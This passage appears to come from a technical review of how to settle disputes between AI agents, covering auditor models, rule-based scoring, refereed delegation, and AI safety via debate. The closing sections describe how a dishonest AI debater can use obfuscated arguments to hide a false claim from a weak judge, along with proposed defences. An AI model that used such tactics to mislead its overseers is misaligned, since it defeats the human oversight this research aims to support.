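The auditor judges the branches on five criteria: whether the facts and arithmetic are correct, whether each step follows from the last, whether the reasoning respects the terms of the question, whether its assumptions are explicit and reasonable, and whether it is concise and free of unsupported steps. In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8. One agent adds the slices together before converting them to pizzas, which mixes up the two sizes. Another counts a seventh person as eating, though only six people eat in the question. The auditor rejects both branches and chooses the third, which correctly gives three pizzas of each kind.

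One wrong choice near the root would discard every correct answer on the rejected branches, so the system can keep several plausible branches open. If they lead to different answers, the auditor compares those branches again or solves the problem itself and checks whether any of their answers matches its own.

Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor not to defer to the majority. Using questions with known answers, they found splits where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one. Training then raised the probability of choosing the right branch relative to the wrong one. The right branch had more support in some examples and less in others, and the order of the branches varied, so the auditor couldn't rely on popularity or position.

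The experiments used three agents, built on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks (school mathematics from GSM8K, two sets of competition mathematics, and multiple-choice exam questions), AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting on average. The advantage was smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, the gain over voting in one system fell from 3.7 points with the weakest model to 0.4 with the strongest.

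The most relevant results come from questions where the majority was wrong but one agent had the right answer. A majority vote always gets these wrong. AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65.35% of them on GSM8K and 81.82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. When the majority was right, it kept the right answer in 97.28% of cases on GSM8K and 91.67% on AMC.

### Comparison with a judge that reads everything

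A simpler design gives a language model the agents' full reasoning and asks it to pick the best answer. When the majority of agents was wrong, this judge picked the right answer in only 6.70% of cases on GSM8K but 72.73% on AMC. The AMC percentages are consistent with a set of only 11 such questions, which would make AgentAuditor's lead there a single question.

The results on two sets of general questions are more informative, because they cover thousands of questions and include an untrained version of the auditor. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. On contested questions, where the three agents did not all agree, the share of right answers was:

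| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24.59% | 44.01% |
| Judge reading all the reasoning | 25.69% | 41.45% |
| AgentAuditor, untrained | 28.80% | 46.06% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 31.91% | 50.74% |

About half of AgentAuditor's lead over the judge therefore comes from examining where the agents diverged, and half from training. On TriviaQA, the judge did worse than a majority vote because it overruled the majority too readily. It did so on 45.7% of contested questions and was right in 29.8% of those cases, while the trained auditor overruled the majority on 25.6% and was right in 38.8% of those cases. AgentAuditor also processed fewer tokens (words or parts of words) per question, 973 compared with the judge's 1,762.

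*Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from the structure itself. Its system also aligns claims across three lines of reasoning, but it draws a graph of which claims support which. On 160 test questions, the full system got 118 right, a version without the graph got 117, and a plain vote got 116.

### Choosing among answers from conflicting documents

Sometimes the agents reason well but rely on sources that disagree. Rakshit and Flanigan (2025), in *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, studied this problem using 813 factual questions, each with extracts from web search results. The extracts conflicted for about a quarter of the questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and a DeepSeek model each wrote an answer and an explanation. One of the three then acted as verifier, choosing the best answer or supplying its own if none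 was satisfactory.

The best single model exactly matched the reference answer on 44.44% of the questions with conflicting extracts. Claude as verifier reached 48.79%, a gain of about nine questions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek gained even less as verifiers. A second round of verification made little difference. When DeepSeek chose among its own answers, it reached only 46.38%.

Showing the verifier the explanations did not reliably help. GPT-4o and DeepSeek chose better on the conflicting questions when they saw only the answers, while Claude chose better with the explanations. A convincing explanation may not show which answer is right. For example, when asked where the surname Tavarez comes from, one model answered Spain, another Portugal and Spain, and the third the Dominican Republic. Each explanation cited real extracts, but the third model had named the country where the surname is most common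 today instead of where it originated.

### When there are only two agents

With two agents, there is no majority for an auditor to overrule or fall back on. Yang and colleagues show that in a simplified dispute between one right branch and one wrong branch, the chance of a correct verdict equals the auditor's accuracy at telling the two apart. Arranging the steps in a tree helps only if it makes that comparison easier.

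Published figures imply that at least one agent was right on about 44% of the contested MuSiQue questions and 62% of the contested TriviaQA ones. On those questions, the trained auditor chose a right answer about 72% of the time for MuSiQue and 81% for TriviaQA. On the rest, every agent was wrong, and the auditor never gave a correct answer because it can only select from what the agents wrote. A verifier for two agents therefore needs to be able to answer "neither" or "undecided". The auditor's choices also depend somewhat on the order of the branches. When Yang and colleagues shuffled them, 11.9% of its decisions changed on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA, though overall accuracy barely moved.

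*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) studied disputes between two answers from the same model. Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. Three other models then read both lines of reasoning, unlabeled and in balanced order, and voted. They chose the later answer, which had more reasoning behind it, in over 90% of disputes. When exactly one answer was right, they picked it 47% of the time on story-based puzzles and 73% on exam questions. These figures are rough, since the percentages imply only 34 and 41 such disputes. Replacing both lines of reasoning with summaries of about equal length weakened the preference for the later answer, but accuracy was 50% on the puzzles and 65% on the exam questions.

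Shen and Yao got better results when the three models solved the question without seeing either answer. On the puzzles, this gave the right answer in 56% of all disputes, including those where both original answers were wrong. Three fresh copies of Qwen3-8B did worse on the puzzles and trailed by more than 30 percentage points on two other benchmarks.

AgentAuditor's results, however, seem to count against solving the problem again. When the majority was wrong on GSM8K, a model that solved the problem again was right in 34.65% of cases, compared with 65.35% for the auditor. But Yang and colleagues usually took that model from the same family as the agents, so it may have repeated the agents' mistakes. Solving a problem again is most useful when the model doing it is different from the agents' models.

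Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their verifier receives two conflicting claims at a time, with some nearby context and a question about the point at issue. It answers the question before comparing the claims, and it doesn't see either agent's final answer or the vote. In tests on 4,868 questions, the system corrected 63 wrong answers from one small model and made 29 right answers wrong. With a second model, it corrected 38 and made seven wrong. The net gains are small, partly because the system changes an answer only when the verifier refutes a claim that the answer depends on.

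All these experiments used questions with known answers. When a question has no known answer, the verifier's own assumptions can decide the dispute. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) found that the values they assigned to an adjudicator determined the overall direction of a debate.

Most of the experiments also compared written reasoning, which is only one part of a provenance chain. If AgentAuditor received the two invoice reports, it would find a split at the first step and almost no reasoning to compare, because each agent had only read a source. It could not open the bank account to check which source was correct. A verifier with access to the account could follow the order of work used by Liu and colleagues. One model would align the records and pass on only the question of whether the company had paid this invoice by Wednesday.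 A second model would answer that question from the account before reading what A or B concluded.

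## When should fixed rules decide instead of a language model?

Fixed rules, written in code, are better when the evidence is in a standard form and someone can state in advance what would settle the dispute. A verifier needs a language model when the evidence is free text, or when it is unclear whether the two claims conflict. Many disputes require both fixed rules and a language model.

### What rules do well and what they miss

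A fixed rule gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same input, but a language model may not, even when its operator fixes the version and sets the temperature (how much randomness goes into its choice of words) to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models judge the same answers ten times under these conditions. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Newer models may be more consistent, but disputes between two trusted agents are likely to include many close calls.

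A rule's verdict can also be explained exactly, by listing the scores or conditions that produced it. Rules are good at tedious checks, too. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) planted gaps in structured records of how a model had looked for security flaws in software, and reports that coded checks found every gap at three of the records' eight stages, with no false alarms. GPT-4.1 found 10% to 75% of the gaps at those stages, apparently because fluent text around a gap made it easy to miss.

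Rules do badly when the same answer can be written in different ways. A program that compares text will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as a disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, found that rules for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while models tend to accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Software tests are an exception, because they are also rules but often pass faulty programs.

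Rules also often fail to detect that two different claims are compatible. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a set of 458 search queries, with results that experts had read and classified. In 276 of them, the sources either agreed or gave answers that could all be correct. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) points out that claims sometimes concern different things with the same name. For instance, A and B could be reporting on invoices from two different suppliers that have the same invoice number. A rule that compares "paid" with "unpaid" would miss this unless both records had a field for the supplier's name.

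In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the right type of conflict for only 70.0% of the test queries. The paper also tested 11 cheaper models that choose from fixed options instead of writing text, and publication dates had no measurable effect on their choices. A program can easily compare dates, so a verifier should leave that comparison to code.

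### The Conflict Resolution Tracer

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a verifier that contains no language model. Their Conflict Resolution Tracer sits between a group of agents and the memory they share. When an agent writes a claim that contradicts the stored one, the tracer gives each claim a score:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

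Each part lies between 0 and 1. Recency starts at 1 and halves at a fixed interval, by default every 24 hours. Trust is the share of the agent's past claims in the same subject area that an outside check confirmed. A new agent starts at 0.5, and the score of an inactive agent drifts back towards 0.5. Evidence depends on the type of source, multiplied by its relevance to the claim:

| Source | Evidence score |
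|---|---|
| User input that the system has authenticated | 1.00 |
| Database record | 0.90 |
| Tool output | 0.85 |
| Document | 0.75 |
| An agent's bare claim | 0.30 |
| Unsigned evidence | 0.10 |

The claim with the higher score wins if it leads by at least 0.05. Otherwise the tracer abstains and keeps both.

The tracer ignores how confident an agent says it is, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating. It calculates the evidence score itself and rejects any claim in which the agent tries to fill in that field. If agents keep switching an entry back and forth, the tracer freezes it, which stops a claim from winning by repetition.

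On Wednesday, A's ledger entry is two days old, so its recency has halved twice. Suppose A's trust score is 0.80, B's is 0.75, and all the evidence is fully relevant. The table shows B's score with its current unsigned summary and the score it would get with a signed result straight from the bank feed.

| Claim | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unpaid, from the ledger | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.650 |
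| B: paid, from the unsigned summary | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.617 |
| B: paid, from a signed bank-feed result | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.867 |

With the unsigned summary, A leads by only 0.033, so the verdict is undecided. If the tracer counted the summary as a bare claim worth 0.30, B would score 0.683 and lead by the same 0.033, which is still too little. With the signed result, B wins easily.

Anyone can see how the tracer reached these verdicts, but it has not checked the bank account, so a signed but false result would win just as easily. The tracer also cannot find that both agents are wrong, for instance after a part payment. Even an undecided verdict has an effect, because the claim already in memory stays active while the new one waits. If A wrote first, an agent that reads only the active entry will still see "unpaid".

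### What abstention costs

Jlassi and colleagues compared the tracer with the simplest rule, under which the latest claim always replaces the stored one. They tested both on Twitter rumours (PHEME), questions answered from web pages (QACC) and an artificial set of agent memories (MSM). On QACC and MSM, they measured wrong overwrites, which are cases where the right answer was among the claims but the rule selected another. PHEME's labels did not allow this.

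| Benchmark and rule | Cases decided | Right when decided | Wrong overwrites among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, latest claim | 100% | 16.00% | – |
| PHEME, tracer | 73.74% | 17.66% | – |
| QACC, latest claim | 89.49% | 38.37% | 12.19% |
| QACC, tracer | 20.61% | 42.16% | 3.92% |
| MSM, latest claim | 96.56% | 58.83% | 23.28% |
| MSM, tracer | 57.73% | 69.17% | 12.73% |

When the tracer decided a case, it was right more often than the simple rule, but this gain was statistically significant only on MSM. It also made fewer wrong overwrites, a drop that was significant on both QACC and MSM. However, its coverage, the share of cases a verifier decides, was lower. On QACC, the tracer gave 214 fewer wrong answers than the simple rule but also 127 fewer right ones.

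The QACC result is weak evidence for the scoring. Recency and trust had the same value for every claim in that test, so a rule based on recency alone could not choose between conflicting claims. That rule still decided 85 of the 495 cases, presumably because the sources in them did not conflict. The tracer decided 102, so only about 17 of its decisions depended on a difference in scores, and all four of its wrong overwrites were probably among them. That would be an error rate of about 24% on contested decisions, compared with about 15% for the simple rule. Seventeen cases are too few to show that the scoring is worse, but there is no sign that it is better. Most of the benefit on QACC came from abstaining.

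Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong overwrite is compared with an open case. On QACC, the tracer left 341 more cases open than the simple rule and made 50 fewer wrong overwrites, so it is the better choice if a wrong overwrite is more than about seven times as harmful as an open case. On MSM, the threshold is about 2.6 times. Paying a 48,000-euro invoice twice would cost far more than having a clerk check the bank account, so a company should accept many abstentions in such disputes. The simple rule might be better for a system that must answer every question at once.

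The tracer's main advantage, giving the same result for the same input, held only when claims arrived one at a time. Jlassi and colleagues replayed three workloads in a fixed order and got an identical final state every time. When agents submitted the same claims simultaneously, the final state matched in 30% of runs on one workload and never on the other two. No claim was lost, but the active claim varied between runs. A reproducible verdict therefore requires processing claims in a fixed order when A and B report at the same moment.

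Language models can abstain, but they seldom do unless they are designed to. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), traditional tools for finding memory errors in programs often returned "unknown", while the language models always gave a definite answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only four errors but raised 354 false alarms.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a model judge that compares two answers in both orders. The system averages the probability the judge gives to each answer, and the judge abstains if the average is too close to even. The system sets the cut-off using earlier cases with known verdicts, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. With the limit at 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong. The guarantee holds only if new cases are of the same kind as the earlier ones, and a company's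 next dispute may not be.

A weak judge can decide few cases under a strict error limit. The same researchers' *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested four small models that judged whether single answers were correct. With a 5% limit on errors, they decided between 0% and 21% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. With a 20% limit, one judge went from deciding 7% of a set of questions to 82% once it could search the web. When a verifier can't decide, getting more evidence may therefore help more than adjusting the threshold.

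A fair comparison between rules and language models requires both to decide the same share of cases, since either can look accurate by deciding only the easy ones. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this comparison using programs that language models wrote to simulate real systems. Coded tests and a judge built on Claude Haiku each chose which of the programs' answers to release. When both released the same number of answers, 1.1% of those the judge released were wrong, compared with 0.2% for the tests. Stronger judges tied with the tests, but on samples that contained at most four wrong answers.

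### Who sets the weights?

The tracer's verdict on the invoice depends on its settings. If recency counted for half the score and the other parts for a quarter each, B's unsigned summary would win by 0.16. If evidence counted for half instead, A would win by 0.23. With equal weights and a recency half-life of a week, which Jlassi and colleagues used for PHEME, A would win by 0.22. All of these settings are defensible, so whoever chooses them may in effect choose the winner.

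The best defence of equal weights is a psychology paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which reviews studies of how well people and simple formulas predict outcomes. One study used test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous university to predict how professors would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the professors' ratings, though this figure covered only 23 students. A formula with weights fitted to the data reached 0.38, and one with equal weights reached 0.48. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. Fitted weights predict better than equal ones only with about 15 to 20 past cases per factor, and a company may not have that many settled disputes.

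However, Dawes first rescaled the factors so that they varied by similar amounts, and the tracer does not. In the invoice dispute, A and B differ by 0.75 on recency and 0.80 on evidence but by only 0.05 on trust, so trust hardly matters despite its equal weight. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (2011) found that in most published indices, the stated weights differ considerably from each factor's actual influence. Dawes's argument also assumes that a higher value on a given factor is either always better or always worse. Recency can violate this assumption because a new summary may describe old data.

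Jlassi and colleagues accept that their tests do not show that equal weights are best. Evidence influenced the PHEME decisions most, while trust had the most influence on the MSM ones, so a single set of weights is unlikely to suit every subject. They suggest choosing the weights and the abstention threshold to minimise the combined losses from wrong overwrites and abstentions. Past disputes can show how often each outcome occurs, but how much worse one is than the other is a business decision. Whoever makes it should be answerable for the losses and should fix the weights before a dispute begins.

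A company can also check whether changing the weights would change the verdict in a particular case. With the signed bank-feed result, B beats A by the required margin whenever recency carries at least an eighth of the total weight. With the unsigned summary, different reasonable weights lead to opposite verdicts, which is a good reason to abstain.

### Code that inspects the result

Code can sometimes check a result directly instead of weighing claims about it. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate desktop software. Human reviewers decided whether the agents had completed each of 120 tasks. Coded checks matched the reviewers' decisions on 113 tasks, and a model judge matched them on 95.

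The model used the agent's log and screenshots, while the code checked the software's internal state. If an agent typed two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot could look right, but the code would find the mistake. The comparison therefore shows the value of direct evidence at least as much as the value of rules.

The selection of tasks also favoured code, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that code could not fully check, for example because it could not tell whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. The coded checks, which a model had written, also needed repair before they did this well. At first they agreed with the human reviewers on only 85.2% of the tasks. Wei and colleagues ran them on 450 practice tasks and compared the results with a model's judgement. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the coded check was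 wrong on 76 of those. Repairs fixed 68 of the 76, and agreement with the human reviewers rose to 94.1%. The model was the less accurate judge, but it helped find faulty checks.

A coded check that contains a mistake would repeat it in every dispute. *VerifierBench* (2026) gives examples from several models that wrote code to test whether an agent had changed a user's location while leaving the name and email address unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol's check misread the profile's format and rejected all six correct results. Claude Opus 4.8's check accepted all six but also accepted 12 of 18 wrong ones, because it didn't properly test whether the name and email address had stayed the same.

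A model sometimes does better than a fixed rule. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents tried to write inputs that would crash a program through a particular security flaw. One rule accepted an input only if the flawed version crashed and the repaired version ran cleanly. This rule discarded 56 correct inputs, while a model judge discarded seven. The rule accepted two wrong inputs and the judge accepted three. The judge had crash reports, many of which named the exact file and line, and could recognise a correct input even when the repaired version crashed for another reason.

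A language model with good access to evidence can still misjudge it. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared tools for detecting invented citations. GPT-5.1 with database access found more of them than a simple lookup program did, but its false-positive rate was about nine times as high because it flagged a citation as soon as one database lacked it.

### Dividing the work

*Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines rules and a model in a way that a verifier could copy. Its agents build structures together, and an agent that gets stuck must decide whether to ask another for help. Fixed rules handle the obvious cases. A weighted score, with weights fitted to records of earlier games, handles most of the rest. A model decides only when the score falls in a middle range, and it receives a short list of scores and options instead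 of the whole conversation. The success rate was 27.5% with rules alone, 31.4% with the score added and 32.8% with the model as well. The model added only 1.4 percentage points, as one would expect if the earlier steps leave it few cases.

A verifier also needs a model at the start, to read the reports and put them into a standard form. In Dawes's terms, the model codes the evidence and the rules combine it. For the invoice, a model would work out which invoice, date and meaning of "paid" each report refers to. Code would then check the signatures, compare the dates and search the bank account for the transfer. If a transfer clearly matched the invoice, the verifier would not need a weighted score. If the account was unavailable, the verifier could use a score with an option to abstain to decide whether the remaining evidence was strong enough. It would use a model again only for a narrow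 question, such as whether the free-text reference on a transfer identifies this invoice, and a person would handle any case that was still open.

The final score can only be as reliable as the initial reading of the evidence. On PHEME, the tracer used a word list to decide whether a tweet supported a rumour, which Jlassi and colleagues identify as the main reason for its poor results. A language model would probably read the tweets better, but its mistakes would also affect the score. If it labelled B's unsigned summary as a signed tool result, B's score would rise from 0.617 to 0.867, and the rule would declare B the winner. Code should therefore assign such labels wherever it can, for instance by checking for a valid signature.

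## When can a weak verifier be sure of the right answer?

Refereed delegation, a method from cryptography, lets a verifier be sure of the right answer when both agents ran the same exactly repeatable program on the same input and at least one ran it correctly. The verifier doesn't need enough computing power to run the whole program itself. Few disputes between AI agents meet these conditions, so researchers have also studied debate, which replaces the steps of a program with arguments and offers a weaker guarantee.

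### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In the 1990s, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied what a weak referee can learn from two powerful parties that contradict each other. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, built a practical system for this situation. A client with a slow computer gives the same program to several servers. If at least one server runs the program exactly as instructed, the client gets the correct result. Their prototype worked with ordinary Windows programs, and they tested it on live cloud services.

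Suppose A and B each run a program of 2²⁰ steps, which is 1,048,576, and return different results. After each step the program has a state, which is everything in its memory at that moment. The agents hash their states, so neither can change its account later. The referee then proceeds as follows:

1. It notes that the agents have the same state at step 0 and different states at step 1,048,576.
2. It asks both for the hash of their state at the midpoint, step 524,288.
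3. If the two hashes match, it keeps the second half of the program. If they differ, it keeps the first half. Either way, the agents agree at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree at its end.
4. It repeats this with the remaining stretch. Each round halves the stretch, so after 20 rounds a single step is left.
5. It obtains the state before that step and checks it against the hash that both agents gave. It then runs the step and rejects any agent whose next state differs from the result.

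This search by halving is called bisection. A program of n steps needs about log₂ n rounds, so a program of a billion steps needs only 30.

To see why the verdict is correct, suppose A is honest. All of A's hashes then describe the true states, and so does any hash of B's that matches A's. The referee therefore starts its one step from a true state and must arrive at A's next state. B gave a different next state, so B loses. B could avoid this only by finding two different states with the same hash, which is practically impossible with a good hash function. The referee doesn't need to know beforehand which agent is honest.

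The guarantee holds only if at least one agent is honest. Two dishonest agents could make the same early mistake and diverge later. The referee would then run its step from a false state and could accept a wrong answer. If both agents return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to settle.

### Verde: refereed delegation for machine learning

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to training and running neural networks. A client could instead demand a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation. For a network with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster compromise, in which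 the server hashes a record of its calculation and reveals only a few randomly chosen parts. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but a cheating server has some chance of passing each check.

Refereed delegation doesn't need a proof, but the state of a neural network can fill many gigabytes, and hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters. Hashing it after every training step would be too slow, so Verde searches for the disagreement on two levels.

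The first search is for the training step. Each of the two parties, which Arun and colleagues call trainers, saves a number of checkpoints during the run, for example 20. The referee compares their hashes and finds the first interval in which the trainers diverge. The trainers then rerun only that interval and save 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and so on until one training step is left. A run of 2²⁰ steps would take five rounds instead of 20, because 20⁵ is larger than 2²⁰. Each trainer would repeat

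1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

of its work, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints it would repeat only about 1%, but the storage for an 8-billion-parameter model would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The other search takes place within that training step, which consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications. Each trainer lists the operators in a fixed order with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry where the lists differ. If the trainers built the network differently, the referee can consult the client's specification. If they fed different numbers into the operator, it can check which numbers match a state they had already agreed on. The referee runs the operator only when the trainers report different outputs from the same inputs. Running it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

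The method also requires honest trainers to produce exactly the same numbers, and ordinary machine learning software doesn't ensure this. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest trainers could appear to be in dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that always add in the same order. This makes less use of the chip's ability to do many things at once. The extra running time, compared with standard software, was:

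| Model and chip | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Since two trainers do the same job, running the larger model this way takes about four times as much computation as one ordinary run, which is still far less than a cryptographic proof would take. The tests used one chip per trainer and 32-bit numbers, whereas large models run on many chips and often use less precise numbers. Extending RepOps to several chips was still future work.

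Gensyn, the company behind Verde, uses it in Judge, a service for AI evaluations that outsiders can check. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes two ways to make checking more efficient. A checker that already has a model's complete answer can process all the words in a single pass, even though the model had to produce them one at a time. For training, a second party could rerun one randomly chosen stretch instead of the whole job, if the penalty for cheating is large enough. Gensyn says that Verde doesn't detect hallucinations. It can show that a particular model produced an answer from a particular prompt, but the answer may still be wrong.

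### Choosing between two opaque models

Sometimes a verifier can question the parties but cannot see how they work. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a learner that has to choose the more accurate of two such models, with help from two competing provers, one of which is honest. In the paper's example, both models predict how proteins interact. Checking a prediction means making the proteins and examining them with an electron microscope, so the learner wants to check as few as possible.

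In the simplest version, the learner sends both provers the same random sample of test questions. Each prover reports both models' predictions and the true answers. If the reports differ, the learner checks any one disputed value. It then discards the report from the prover that was wrong and chooses the model with fewer errors in the other prover's report. One check is enough because an honest prover never reports a false value.

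If the models differ on only one question in a billion, a random sample of questions will probably include none on which they disagree. The learner then needs a sample of just those questions, and it can't trust either prover to choose it. Bisection solves this problem too. One prover states how many such questions there are in total and how many are in each half of the full set. The other prover names a half whose count is wrong, if there is one. They repeat this with that half until one question remains, which the learner checks. Once the learner can trust the totals, it can draw a fair sample itself.

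The learner then very probably chooses a model that makes at most 1 + ε times as many errors as the better one, where ε can be arbitrarily small. With ε = 0.1, if the better model is wrong on 1% of questions, the chosen model is wrong on at most 1.1%. The learner still looks up only one true answer, whereas with a single prover it would have to look up almost all the true answers to do as well.

The provers do the hard computation, and in general the time they need grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this, though the provers can be fast in special cases, such as when a model depends on only a few known features. For now, the result is mostly of theoretical interest.

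Checking a single point of disagreement is a safe way to choose between two answers only if one of them is entirely correct. Suppose agents A and B each submit a list of 500 bank transactions. The verifier checks one entry on which they differ and accepts the whole list from the agent that got it right. If each list has one mistake, in different entries, the verifier will accept one of the mistakes, and which one depends on the entry it checks.

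### Why ordinary agents rarely qualify

Canetti and colleagues note in *Refereed Learning* that known refereed delegation protocols are for fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full. The invoice dispute doesn't fit, because A and B ran no shared program. Rerunning either agent's first step would only show that the agent had carried it out correctly, not whether the ledger or the bank feed was the right place to look.

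Language models also give varying outputs for the same input. Reproducible operators can remove this variation if both parties run the same open-weight model with the same settings and the same source of randomness. They don't help when a company can reach a model only through its provider's service. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* points out that providers can update such models without telling anyone, so no one can reproduce an old answer with confidence.

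The sources change too, so the verifier can replay A's Monday query exactly only if the company saved a copy of Monday's ledger.

The most important difference is that a disagreement in refereed delegation proves at least one party departed from the program, because two honest parties always get the same result. Two ordinary agents can disagree even when both follow their instructions, and both can be wrong, as they would be after a part payment.

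Even when all the conditions hold, a program can run correctly on inputs that are wrong. If both agents ran the same matching program on a copy of the bank feed that lacked Tuesday's transfers, they could execute it correctly and still wrongly conclude that the invoice was unpaid.

A company can still enable a weak verifier to settle some disputes with certainty by putting calculations into fixed code and saving a copy of each input. This works for disputes about the calculations, but not for disputes about the inputs.

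### Debate: arguments instead of computation steps

For questions that no fixed program can answer, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. One side wins, whereas agents in the multi-agent debates that Motger and colleagues reviewed often try to reach a shared answer.

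Debate is meant to narrow a large question down to one that the judge can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to some software, and its opponent claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first system goes through the function step by step, and the opponent objects to one step, which calls an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number instead of reading the whole change.

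In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions harder than any it could solve alone. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, which have a reasonably fast method of solution. If one expert gives the judge an argument to check, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate with enough rounds lets the judge settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, which may take far more computing power than any real system has.

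The judge also needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which one side writes down the result of every operation in a calculation and the other side points to one that is wrong. If the calculation has s simple operations with two inputs each, the judge has to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the pointer, and the other three bits are the operation's result and its two inputs. For 2²⁰ operations this comes to 23 bits. As in refereed delegation, the judge checks a single step, but here the opponent finds it.

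### Arguments too tangled to refute

An opponent can't always find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe obfuscated arguments, a problem that came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. Both sides may know that the argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. If one claim in 100 is false, an honest opponent who has to guess will pick the false one 1% of the time. Telling the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

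Asking the debaters to write out every step in full may not work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could check may be far too long to write, even when the version an AI system could check is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply from 2025, prover-estimator debate, changes who has to find the mistake:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
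2. The estimator gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim.
4. If the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong, the estimator wins.

An honest estimator that faces 100 suspicious claims can give low probabilities to many of them instead of having to find the false one. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is can't reliably identify which probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

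This protection makes some true claims harder to defend. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. The judge will reject a correct argument if every practical way of breaking it down is unstable. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

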